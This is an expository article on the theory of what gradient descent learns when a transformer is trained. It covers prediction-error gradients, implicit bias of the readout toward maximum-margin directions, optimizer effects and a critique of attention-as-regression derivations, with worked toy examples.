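# What gradient descent learns when a transformer is trained: theory and evidence

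## How a transformer is trained, and what theory asks about it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of weights, and they start out random. A procedure called gradient descent then changes them a little at a time, in the direction that raises the probability of the token that actually followed.

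During training, the network comes to represent facts about the text, such as whether the last noun was plural, even though it is trained only to predict the next token. Theorists try to explain how these representations arise by deriving them from the training procedure and the statistics of the text. To follow their work, one needs to know what a transformer computes and exactly how gradient descent changes its weights.

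### One prediction from start to finish

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers for the source sentence and another for the target. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) explains that most language models now use a single stack and predict each token from the tokens before it. These earlier tokens are called the context.

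A toy model has the vocabulary "the", "cat" and "sat", and each of its vectors has two entries. The context is "the cat", and the next word in the training text is "sat".

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Without the second vector, the rest of the model would ignore word order. Suppose the sums are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ for "the" and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ for "cat".

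Next comes an attention head, the component that moves information between positions. (Attention is the only place where tokens interact, as *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) stresses; everything else in a transformer works on one position at a time.) The head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together give a score, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the mixture of values in those proportions:

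$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that high-dimensional vectors would otherwise produce very large scores, at which the softmax has almost no gradient. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so the model cannot use the text it is meant to predict.

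In the toy model the queries and keys are single numbers. Let the query of "cat" be 1, the key of "the" 1.1 and the key of "cat" 0. The scores are 1.1 and 0, and the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are $(1.2, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0)$, the mixture is $(1, 0)$. A real head would multiply this by one more matrix, which we take to be the identity. The model adds the result to the vector already at the position, which gives $(0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)$.

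That sum is the hidden state $h$, the vector that represents the context at a given layer. A full transformer repeats this procedure over many layers. Each layer has several heads in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward network each add their output to the hidden state, so it is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, the hidden state has 12,288 entries, and each layer has 96 heads with queries, keys and values of 128 entries, according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026).

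The last matrix, the readout $W$ (also called the unembedding), has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final hidden state is that token's logit, or score, and another softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

With readout rows $(1,1)$ for "the", $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(1,-1)$ for "sat", the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The arithmetic is the same for real vocabularies, which often have between 30,000 and more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

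### The prediction error

The training text continued with "sat", to which the toy model gave a probability of 9 percent. Cross-entropy, the training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, here $-\ln 0.090 = 2.41$. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. It is computed at every position in the training text at once, so the model is scored on predicting "cat" from "the", "sat" from "the cat", and so on through the corpus.

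To lower the loss one has to know how it responds to each logit. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) has the short derivation. Write $y$ for the target, a vector with a 1 at the observed token and 0 elsewhere. Because $\log p_v = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and because the entries of $y$ sum to one, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_v y_v z_v + \log \sum_u e^{z_u} .$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_v$ is $-y_v$. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $p_v$ again. So

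$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v .$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target. Most of the theory starts from this difference, the prediction error, but its name varies. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) calls it the "softmax residual" to distinguish it from the linear residual of a squared-error loss. The entries of the prediction error always sum to zero. In the toy model they are 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910.

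The derivation also holds when $y$ is a vector of frequencies rather than a single 1. If the same context occurs a hundred times in the corpus and "sat" follows it sixty times, the average gradient over those occurrences is $p$ minus the vector of observed frequencies, whose entry for "sat" is 0.6. This gradient is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. This is how the statistics of a text enter the training signal, and why so many of the derivations end in tables of counts.

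### From the error to the weights

Logits are not weights, and gradient descent can only change weights. The chain rule carries the error backwards, and at the readout it splits in two. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) writes out both halves:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\, w_v = W^\top (p - y) .$$

The gradient for each token's readout row is the hidden state multiplied by that token's error, summed over all positions in the batch. The gradient for the hidden state at each position is the sum of the readout rows, each multiplied by its token's error.

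One step of gradient descent subtracts from every weight its gradient times a small number, the learning rate $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, an enormous value that keeps the changes visible, and with only the readout allowed to change, the toy model's update looks like this:

| Token | Readout row | Logit | Probability | Error | Row after the step | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.452 |
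| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | (0.878, −0.122) | 0.253 |
| sat | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.910 | (1.455, −0.545) | 0.295 |

The row for "sat" has moved towards the hidden state, and the other two rows have moved away from it. The loss has fallen from 2.41 to 1.22. The probability of "cat" has risen slightly, even though "cat" was wrong and its logit fell, because "the" was wrong with a higher probability. The logit of "the" therefore fell more, and the probability it lost went to both "sat" and "cat".

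The gradient at the hidden state is $0.665\,(1,1) + 0.245\,(1,0) - 0.910\,(1,-1) = (0, 1.575)$. Its first entry is zero because all three readout rows have the same first entry and the errors sum to zero. In general, any component shared by all the rows cancels, so only the differences between rows affect this gradient. Here gradient descent pushes the second entry down, which would raise the logit of "sat" and lower that of "the".

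However, the model computes the hidden state afresh for each context instead of storing it as a weight, so the gradient passes further back, to the embeddings and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) traces it through a single head using the same chain rule. In real training, the readout and all these other weights change in the same step, so the readout and the hidden states each adjust to the other while both are changing. This mutual dependence makes the mathematics hard.

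Theorists usually smooth the steps out. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jumps merge into a continuous path called gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $t$ for training time. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) is one of many analyses that adopt it. Along this path the loss changes at the rate $-\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert^2$, so it can never rise, whereas a finite step can overshoot. The flow is also a differential equation, and for some simple networks it has a solution one can write down.

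"Gradient descent" is a loose name for how a language model's weights are updated in practice. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent history of its gradients, and they raised the learning rate over the first 4,000 steps before letting it decay.

### Three things called gradient descent

The name is looser still in the literature, where it covers two further procedures that leave the weights alone.

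One of them changes hidden states directly. In *Deriving Transformer Architectures from Implicit Multinomial Regression*, Actor, Gruber and Cyr (2025) hold a linear classifier fixed and let its input vectors follow the negative gradient of the cross-entropy, which is the direction just computed, $-W^\top(p - y)$. (They call these vectors "features", a word with a narrower meaning below.) In the toy model, a step of size 0.5 in this direction would move the hidden state from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.212)$ and raise the probability of "sat" from 0.090 to 0.266 without changing any weights. But the formula includes the correct answer, $y$, which isn't available to a model while it is predicting a token. Actor and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the true labels.

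The other is a claim about what happens inside a finished model when it processes a prompt. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay as they were, an ability called in-context learning. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider prompts made of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input whose $y$ is missing. An ordinary statistician might fit a linear map $y = Ax$ to the $N$ pairs by descent on the squared error. One step changes the map by

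$$\Delta A = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (A x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

and so changes the prediction for the new input $x$ by $\Delta A\, x$. They give explicit weights for an attention layer, simplified by leaving out the softmax, that makes exactly this change to the vectors passing through it. The map $A$ is stored nowhere. The loss comes from the examples in the prompt, so here the answers are available, unlike the unknown next token. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) has a related construction for a cross-entropy loss, in which the layers imitate descent steps on a multinomial regression, meaning a linear map from fixed input vectors to logits.

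A statement of this last type describes what a transformer with certain weights computes. It would remain true if someone had set those weights by hand, even if training would never produce them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes the same distinction. In their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained the transformer's own weights with Adam, as a separate process with a separate loss. It is therefore best to use "gradient descent" without qualification only for the training of the weights.

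### Which features follow, and how would one know?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that every part of training can be inspected, including the architecture, the data, the loss, the update rule and the weights at every step. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, have mostly described the mechanisms they find. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see a good deal of room for work on why those mechanisms form.

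For language models, the question becomes which features follow from the loss, the data and the update rule. A feature here is a property of the context that the hidden state encodes, such as whether the last noun is singular or plural. This is a working definition; Simon and colleagues list a formal one among the field's open problems, along with which statistics of the data a model learns from.

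The loss and the training data don't fully determine the weights a transformer learns. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and passes it to the readout. It has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is approximate the bigram statistics, how often each token directly follows each other token. The loss and the data therefore determine what the product of the readout and embedding matrices should approximate, but not the individual matrices. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the readout keeps all the probabilities the same, but can change the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them. If training reliably arrives at one such arrangement and not another, the update rule and the starting weights must be the reason. This tendency to reach particular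 solutions among equally good ones is called implicit bias.

Knowing what a transformer could represent doesn't help much either. Halverson points out that theorems about which functions a network can approximate don't show whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

A useful derivation has to go further and predict something checkable, such as a quantity that can be computed from the text before training and should later appear in the weights or hidden states. There are several kinds of evidence for such claims. Exact algebra, like the formula for the prediction error, holds for any network that ends in a linear readout and a softmax, but it describes a single training step, not the result of many. Solvable models simplify the network, for instance by removing every nonlinearity between its layers, until a formula can describe the whole course of training. Theorems about simplified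 transformers keep the attention but omit other parts; *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training*, for example, treats a single layer without feed-forward blocks, residual additions or normalization. In experiments on synthetic languages, the researcher writes the rules that generate the text and so knows which properties of the context a perfect predictor would need. Measurements on real language models compare a prediction with the weights and hidden states that result from training on natural text, sometimes at many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), but nobody knows the true rules of the language to check against.

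## Training the readout alone as multinomial regression

Training only the readout, with the hidden states fixed, is multinomial regression. Fixing the hidden states removes the mutual dependence between them and the readout that makes the full problem hard.

When only the readout is trained, the loss is a convex function of its weights, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. The loss is convex because, for one prediction, it is a linear function of the logits plus $\log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is convex, and the logits are linear in the readout. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with small enough steps it brings the loss arbitrarily close to the lowest value any readout can reach. The remaining questions are how low that value is and, since many readouts may do equally well, which one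 training produces.

### Matching averages

Suppose the training text contains $m$ distinct contexts. Context $j$ has the hidden state $h_j$ and accounts for a share $\pi_j$ of all the predictions, and token $v$ follows it with observed frequency $y_{jv}$. The model gives that token the probability $p_{jv}$. Averaging the readout gradient from the previous section over the whole text gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j\,(p_{jv} - y_{jv})\,h_j .$$

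Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write the same gradient as a product of matrices. If some readout minimizes the loss, its gradient is zero, so for every token $v$

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, p_{jv}\, h_j = \sum_j \pi_j\, y_{jv}\, h_j .$$

The left side sums the hidden states weighted by the probability the model gives to $v$, and the right side sums them weighted by how often $v$ actually came next. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 when the last noun was plural and 0 otherwise. For the token "are", the equation for that entry means that the model's average probability of "are" after plural nouns equals its observed frequency there.

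A trained readout is therefore right on average about every property that has its own entry in the hidden state. It can still be wrong about single contexts, as long as the errors cancel. For instance, it can give "are" too much probability after "the dogs" and too little after "the cats". The errors can't cancel if the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. Then the equation holds only if $p_{jv} = y_{jv}$ for every context and token.

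### The entropy of the data

Even a perfect match leaves some loss, because the same context can have several continuations. Adding and subtracting $\log y_{jv}$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_j \pi_j \sum_v y_{jv} \log y_{jv}}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \pi_j \sum_v y_{jv} \log \frac{y_{jv}}{p_{jv}}}_{\text{KL divergence}} .$$

The entropy depends only on the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree everywhere. So no readout or network can bring the training loss below the entropy.

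Many readouts cannot bring the loss down to the entropy. Godey and Artzi restate a condition for this from Yang and colleagues (2018). The logits of all contexts form a table with one row per context and one column per token. Each entry is a dot product of two $D$-dimensional vectors, so the table has rank at most $D$, and taking the log of the softmax raises the rank by at most one. If every observed frequency is positive, the loss can therefore equal the entropy only when the table of log-frequencies has rank at most $D + 1$. This condition is demanding in Godey and Artzi's training runs, where $D$ was at most 4,096 and the vocabulary had 49,152 tokens.

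### A token that never follows

Most tokens never follow a given context, so most of the observed frequencies are zero. A softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so no finite weights reach the minimum that the matching condition describes. This raises the question of where training takes the weights instead.

Take a single context after which token A follows 75 percent of the time, B 25 percent, and C never. The entropy is 0.562 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Let the hidden state have length 1 and let the readout start at zero. Under gradient flow each logit then changes at the rate $y_v - p_v$. Solving these equations numerically gives the following course, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

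| Time | Logit of A minus logit of B | Logit of C | Probability of C | Loss above the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0.536 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.3 | 24% | 0.325 |
| 10 | 1.18 | −1.3 | 5.9% | 0.061 |
| 100 | 1.11 | −2.8 | 0.67% | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | −4.3 | 0.067% | 0.00067 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | −5.9 | 0.0067% | 0.000067 |

The gap between A and B overshoots slightly before settling at $\log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, the log-odds of the two tokens. It overshoots because it keeps growing until the probability of A exceeds that of B by 0.5. While C still has some probability, the probabilities of A and B sum to less than 1, so a difference of 0.5 requires a ratio above 3.

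The logit of C never converges. It falls at a rate equal to C's probability, which shrinks exponentially as the logit drops further below those of A and B. The gap between C's logit and the average of the other two therefore grows like the logarithm of time, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in time, and the excess loss shrinks like $2/(3t)$.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, solve the related case in which $k$ tokens out of a vocabulary of $V$ are equally likely and the others never occur. The gap $\Delta$ between the logits of seen and unseen tokens obeys

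$$\frac{k^2}{V}\left(e^{\Delta} - 1\right) + \frac{k(V-k)}{V}\,\Delta = t .$$

Late in training the exponential dominates, so $\Delta$ grows like $\log t$, and the excess loss is about $k(V-k)/(Vt)$. With a large vocabulary this is close to $k/t$, so a context with a hundred possible continuations needs about a hundred times as much training as a context with one for its loss to get equally close to its entropy. Rare contexts also take longer to learn. If the hidden states are perpendicular to one another, each context is learned independently, with time multiplied by its share $\pi_j$ of the text.

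### Many contexts sharing one readout

With several contexts, the readout must get all the log-odds right at once and also lower the probability of every unseen token. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) identifies two conditions the data must satisfy for this to be possible.

One is compatibility: there must be a readout that gives the right log-odds for every pair of tokens $a, b$ seen after the same context,

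$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot h_j = \log \frac{y_{ja}}{y_{jb}} .$$

The other is separability: there must be a readout, usually a different one, that ranks every seen token $a$ above every unseen token $c$ without favouring any of the seen tokens over another,

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot h_j = 0, \qquad (w_a - w_c) \cdot h_j \geq 1 .$$

Let $W^{p}$ be a readout that satisfies the compatibility equations and $W^{d}$ one that satisfies the separability conditions. Adding $\gamma W^{d}$ to $W^{p}$ doesn't change the odds among seen tokens, and as $\gamma$ grows, the probability of each unseen token shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma}$. The loss therefore approaches the entropy, but it stays above the entropy for every finite readout.

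Thrampoulidis proves that both conditions hold whenever the hidden states are linearly independent and have more entries than there are distinct contexts. These requirements aren't necessary, since one of the paper's examples has three contexts and only two dimensions, and training still brings the loss down to the entropy.

When the conditions hold, the readout could usually grow in infinitely many directions. The loss alone doesn't determine which one it takes, so the direction depends on implicit bias.

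### The direction of growth

Seven years before Thrampoulidis's paper reached the next-token case, classifiers with one correct label per input had already raised the same question. Such data are separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. The loss can then approach zero, but only if the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on such data produces weights of the form

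$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1, the margin being the gap in score between the correct label and its closest rival. Equivalently, it points in the direction with the largest possible margin for weights of a given length. This is the solution a support vector machine computes deliberately, yet nothing in the loss mentions margins.

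This happens for the same reason that C's logit fell so slowly. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and descent keeps adding to the weights in the direction that increases those margins. Soudry and colleagues prove the result first for two labels and then for any number of labels under cross-entropy. In both cases, the limit doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the learning rate if it is small enough.

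Thrampoulidis's theorem extends this to contexts with several possible next tokens. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of changes to the readout built from the matrices $(e_a - e_b) h_j^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are both seen after context $j$ and $e_a$ is the vector with a 1 at token $a$ and 0 elsewhere. A change perpendicular to all of these leaves every score difference among seen tokens as it was. After $k$ steps of gradient descent the readout is approximately

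$$W_k \approx W^{\star} + R_k\, \frac{W^{\mathrm{mm}}}{\lVert W^{\mathrm{mm}} \rVert}, \qquad R_k \to \infty .$$

Here $W^{\star}$ is the only matrix in $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies the compatibility equations, and $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is the smallest matrix that satisfies the separability conditions. In the example with A, B and C, $W^{\star}$ gives the logits 0.55, −0.55 and 0, and $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ gives 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The log-odds between A and B therefore come from $W^{\star}$, while $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is the reason C's logit falls without limit.

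The proof first uses convexity to show that the loss must approach the entropy, which forces the part of the readout inside $\mathcal{F}$ towards $W^{\star}$ and the rest towards infinite length. Adding $R\,W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ to $W^{\star}$ puts every unseen token's logit below those of the seen tokens by at least $R$, up to a constant, so the excess loss is at most a constant times $e^{-R}$. Adding a matrix of the same length in any other direction either changes the odds among seen tokens or leaves some unseen token's logit only $(1-\delta)R$ below a seen token's, for some positive $\delta$. The excess loss is then at least a constant times $e^{-(1-\delta)R}$, which is far larger than $e^{-R}$ when $R$ is large. Thrampoulidis applies this argument to gradient descent by comparing the readout at each step with one that has the same part in $\mathcal{F}$ but grows in the direction of $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$.

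If every context has only one next token, $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the zero matrix, the entropy is zero, and the theorem reduces to the multiclass result of Soudry and colleagues. In 2018, Ji and Telgarsky had found a similar split into a finite part and a part that grows in a maximum-margin direction, for two-label data that no linear classifier separates completely. Their result doesn't cover larger vocabularies or contexts with several next tokens.

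$W^{\star}$ depends on how often each token follows each context, while $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ depends only on which tokens ever follow each context. In the two-dimensional example, one word occurs after a single context, and its row in $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ points almost exactly along that context's hidden state. Two other words follow the same pair of contexts with different frequencies. Their rows in $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ must be identical, because swapping the two words leaves the conditions that define $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ unchanged. Because the $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ part keeps growing, the angles between the rows of the readout eventually reflect which words can occur where, and the frequencies contribute only finite offsets.

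Thrampoulidis checked the theorem on synthetic data chosen to satisfy its assumptions, with 50 contexts, 60 dimensions and a vocabulary of 10 tokens, 6 of which could follow each context. In agreement with the theorem, the loss approached the entropy of about 1.445 nats over 10,000 steps of gradient descent. The weights grew, their direction turned towards $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$, and their component in $\mathcal{F}$ converged to $W^{\star}$.

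### Other optimizers

The maximum-margin direction belongs to gradient descent in particular. Soudry and colleagues trained a two-label classifier with Adam on a small dataset in which they had multiplied one coordinate of every input by 20, and it converged to a visibly different direction. Thrampoulidis, on the other hand, saw Adam head for the same direction as gradient descent, only faster. The inputs in that experiment were random vectors without such a difference in scale, which may be why the two optimizers agreed. (Adam also has trouble with rare words, the subject of *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026).)

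More recent papers often start from the optimizer and identify the norm that defines its margin. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) does this for Muon, an optimizer designed for weight matrices. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) covers families of matrix norms when each step uses only a sample of the data.

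Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, have the most exact result. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to one before taking a step, so the steps don't shrink when the gradient does. In the first phase of their analysis, each context is a single token with exactly one successor, and the token vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Starting from zero, the readout then has the largest possible margin relative to its largest singular value after a single step. From then on, the gap between the right token and every other equals the sum of the learning rates so far. If the learning rate starts at $\eta$ and falls as one over the square root of the step number, the loss after $T$ steps is at most $(K-1)e^{-\eta\sqrt{T}}$ for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, whereas with gradient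 descent it falls only like $1/T$. (A second phase trains attention, where margins also appear.)

All three works assume one correct label per input. They show that the logarithmic slowness comes from gradient descent's shrinking steps, but they do not address what these optimizers do when more than one token can follow a context.

### How much training the limit takes

Under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges far more slowly than the loss. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, its distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million.

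They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and saw the pattern one would expect from the linear theory. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The network's error rate on validation images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. According to the theory, this can happen because the direction of the weights is still improving while their growing norm makes each remaining mistake more confident. The same problem can arise in the readout of a language model. If C never follows a context in the training text but does follow it in new text, the loss on that token grows for as long as training continues.

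Penalizing the weights or logits changes the solution. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) contrasts plain cross-entropy, which approaches its lowest value only as the margin goes to infinity, with cross-entropy plus a convex penalty on the logits, which has its optimum at a finite margin.

Training on sampled text can also keep the loss above the entropy. In Zucchet and colleagues' analysis, each step uses one observed next token instead of the true distribution, so the logits of the $k$ possible tokens scatter around the path of gradient flow. At a constant learning rate, this scatter leaves an excess loss proportional to $(k-1)/k$, which is zero if only one token can follow.

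Transformers seem to show the same incompleteness. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 4 million weights on 100 million tokens, sampled from a table of which word follows each pair of words in a collection of children's stories. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model predicted those with more possible continuations less accurately, and it consistently gave some probability to words that never follow. Longer training helped all contexts about equally, but a larger hidden state or training on the exact distribution helped mainly those with more possible continuations, so slow convergence isn't the only cause.

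### Contexts that occur only once

Language models have far more distinct contexts than hidden dimensions, so they don't meet Thrampoulidis's sufficient condition, but this may matter less than it seems. Zucchet and colleagues used Adam to train a readout on random 128-dimensional hidden states with a vocabulary of 128 tokens. The readout identified the possible next tokens for 1,028 contexts when each had 4 of them, and for 385 contexts when each had 16. The test required only that the right tokens rank highest, which is easier than getting their probabilities right. Still, both counts are well above the number of dimensions, and in their theory the number of contexts is roughly proportional to $DV/k$, where $D$ is the hidden dimension, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens per context.

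A more serious problem is that long contexts rarely repeat. Godey and Artzi counted the contexts in batches of up to a few million tokens of web text, taking all the preceding tokens in a document as the context, and found that nearly all were unique. Zucchet and colleagues likewise note that, beyond a few tokens, each context appears at most a handful of times. Thrampoulidis argues that contexts naturally repeat in a vast training set, and considers it "essentially improbable" that each would have a single next token, which is plausible for contexts of a few words. A context that occurs once has one observed successor, with a frequency of 1, so there are no log-odds to learn. If nearly all contexts occur once, the entropy of the training data is close to zero, and a model whose loss reached it would have memorized the text.

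Suppose "she poured the tea into the" occurs once, followed by "cup", and "he poured the tea into the" occurs once, followed by "mug". If the two hidden states are different enough, training the readout drives both predictions towards certainty. If they are identical, the loss depends only on the pooled counts, so the best readout gives each word a probability of one half, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per prediction instead of zero. The data are not separable in this case, because the readout would have to rank each word above the other for the same vector. Yet an even split is probably the better forecast when "they poured the tea into the" appears in new text. The log-odds worth learning are therefore those of groups of contexts with similar hidden states, and a regression on fixed hidden states cannot change these groups.

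## Deriving attention blocks from multinomial regression

*Interpreting Transformer Architectures as Implicit Multinomial Regression* (Actor, Gruber and Cyr, 2025), an earlier version of their paper mentioned above, reverses the usual regression setup by fixing the readout and letting the hidden states follow the gradient. The resulting path resembles a stack of attention layers, and the paper proposes that a transformer's layers follow such a path during the forward pass. Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't describe how gradient descent changes a transformer's weights during training.

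### From a gradient to an attention layer

The gradient of the loss with respect to one hidden state is $W^\top(p - y)$. If $c$ is the token that actually came next, this equals

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_c .$$

The sum is an average of the readout rows, weighted by a softmax of their dot products with $h$. An attention head computes the same kind of average. Here $h$ is the query, and each readout row is both a key and a value. In the toy model, the query $(1, 1)$ gives the three rows weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their average is $(1, 0.575)$. Subtracting the row for "sat", $(1, -1)$, gives the gradient calculated earlier, $(0, 1.575)$.

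Under gradient flow, the hidden state changes at the rate $w_c - \sum_v p_v w_v$. To turn this continuous motion into layers, Actor and colleagues use operator splitting, a numerical method that applies the terms of a differential equation one after the other:

$$h' = h - \sum_v p_v w_v, \qquad h'' = h' + w_c .$$

The first half-step is attention with a residual connection, which combines the layer's output with its input. The second is a linear map of the label, also with a residual connection. In the toy model, the hidden state moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0.425)$ and then to $(1, -0.575)$, which raises the probability of "sat" from 9 to 53 percent. Since $w_c$ doesn't depend on $h$, the two half-steps together are exactly one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.

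The keys and values here are fixed rows of the readout, whereas a language model's attention layers draw them from other positions in the text. To get self-attention, Actor and colleagues make the scores quadratic. If the rows of $Z$ are the hidden states at all positions and $\theta$ is a symmetric matrix, the scores are $Z\theta Z^\top$, one for each pair of positions. The labels $C$ must then also pair positions with positions, instead of naming the next token. The update becomes

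$$Z' = Z - 2\,\mathrm{softmax}(Z\theta Z^\top)\, Z\theta, \qquad Z'' = Z' + (C + C^\top)\, Z'\theta .$$

This is self-attention in which queries and keys come from the same matrix, but the factor of 2 comes from an error in the proof. Each hidden state enters the scores twice, as a row and as a column, so the gradient contains both an attention matrix and its transpose. The proof treats the two as equal, but they usually differ because the attention matrix is normalized by row and its transpose by column. For example, if two positions have scores of 1 and 2 with themselves and 0 with each other, the first position's weight on the second is 0.27 in the attention matrix and 0.12 in its transpose. The correct gradient is therefore ordinary self-attention plus a second term that has no counterpart in a transformer.

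### The role of the correct label

The second half-step adds $w_c$, the readout row of the correct token, so the update can raise accuracy without extracting anything from the context. Suppose there are ten possible tokens and every context starts with the same uninformative hidden state, zero. The softmax then gives each token a probability of 10 percent, and the update moves the hidden state to $w_c$ minus the average of the ten readout rows. If those rows are perpendicular and equally long, the correct token has the highest score in every context, so accuracy rises from chance to 100 percent with no contribution from the attention step.

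The attention half-step on its own uses only the model's current prediction. In the toy model, it lowers the probability of "the" from 0.665 to 0.480, but "the" is still the most likely token. An informative test of the update would have to measure accuracy without giving it the correct tokens. Actor and colleagues suggest that an "oracle", perhaps a feed-forward network, could supply them instead. But that network would have to predict the next token from the context, which is the problem the whole model is meant to solve.

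Even with the labels, the flow would produce few interesting features. Since the readout is fixed, the hidden state takes the place of the weights in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. If some direction ranks the correct token above all others, the hidden state grows without limit, and its direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which depends only on the correct token. The hidden states of all contexts with the same next token would therefore end up pointing the same way. Other differences between them, such as whether the last noun was plural, would become negligible relative to their length.

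### Other differences from a transformer

The update subtracts the attention term, whereas a transformer adds it. This matters little, because a learned value matrix can include the minus sign.

The normalization is a more serious difference. The single-hidden-state formulas above use a softmax over tokens, as a language model does. Actor and colleagues define their softmax over positions, separately for each class, and assume that each class is the correct label at exactly one position. For a language model, that assumption would mean that every token in the vocabulary comes next exactly once in each text. Replacing their softmax with one over tokens fixes the linear case and gives ordinary attention weights.

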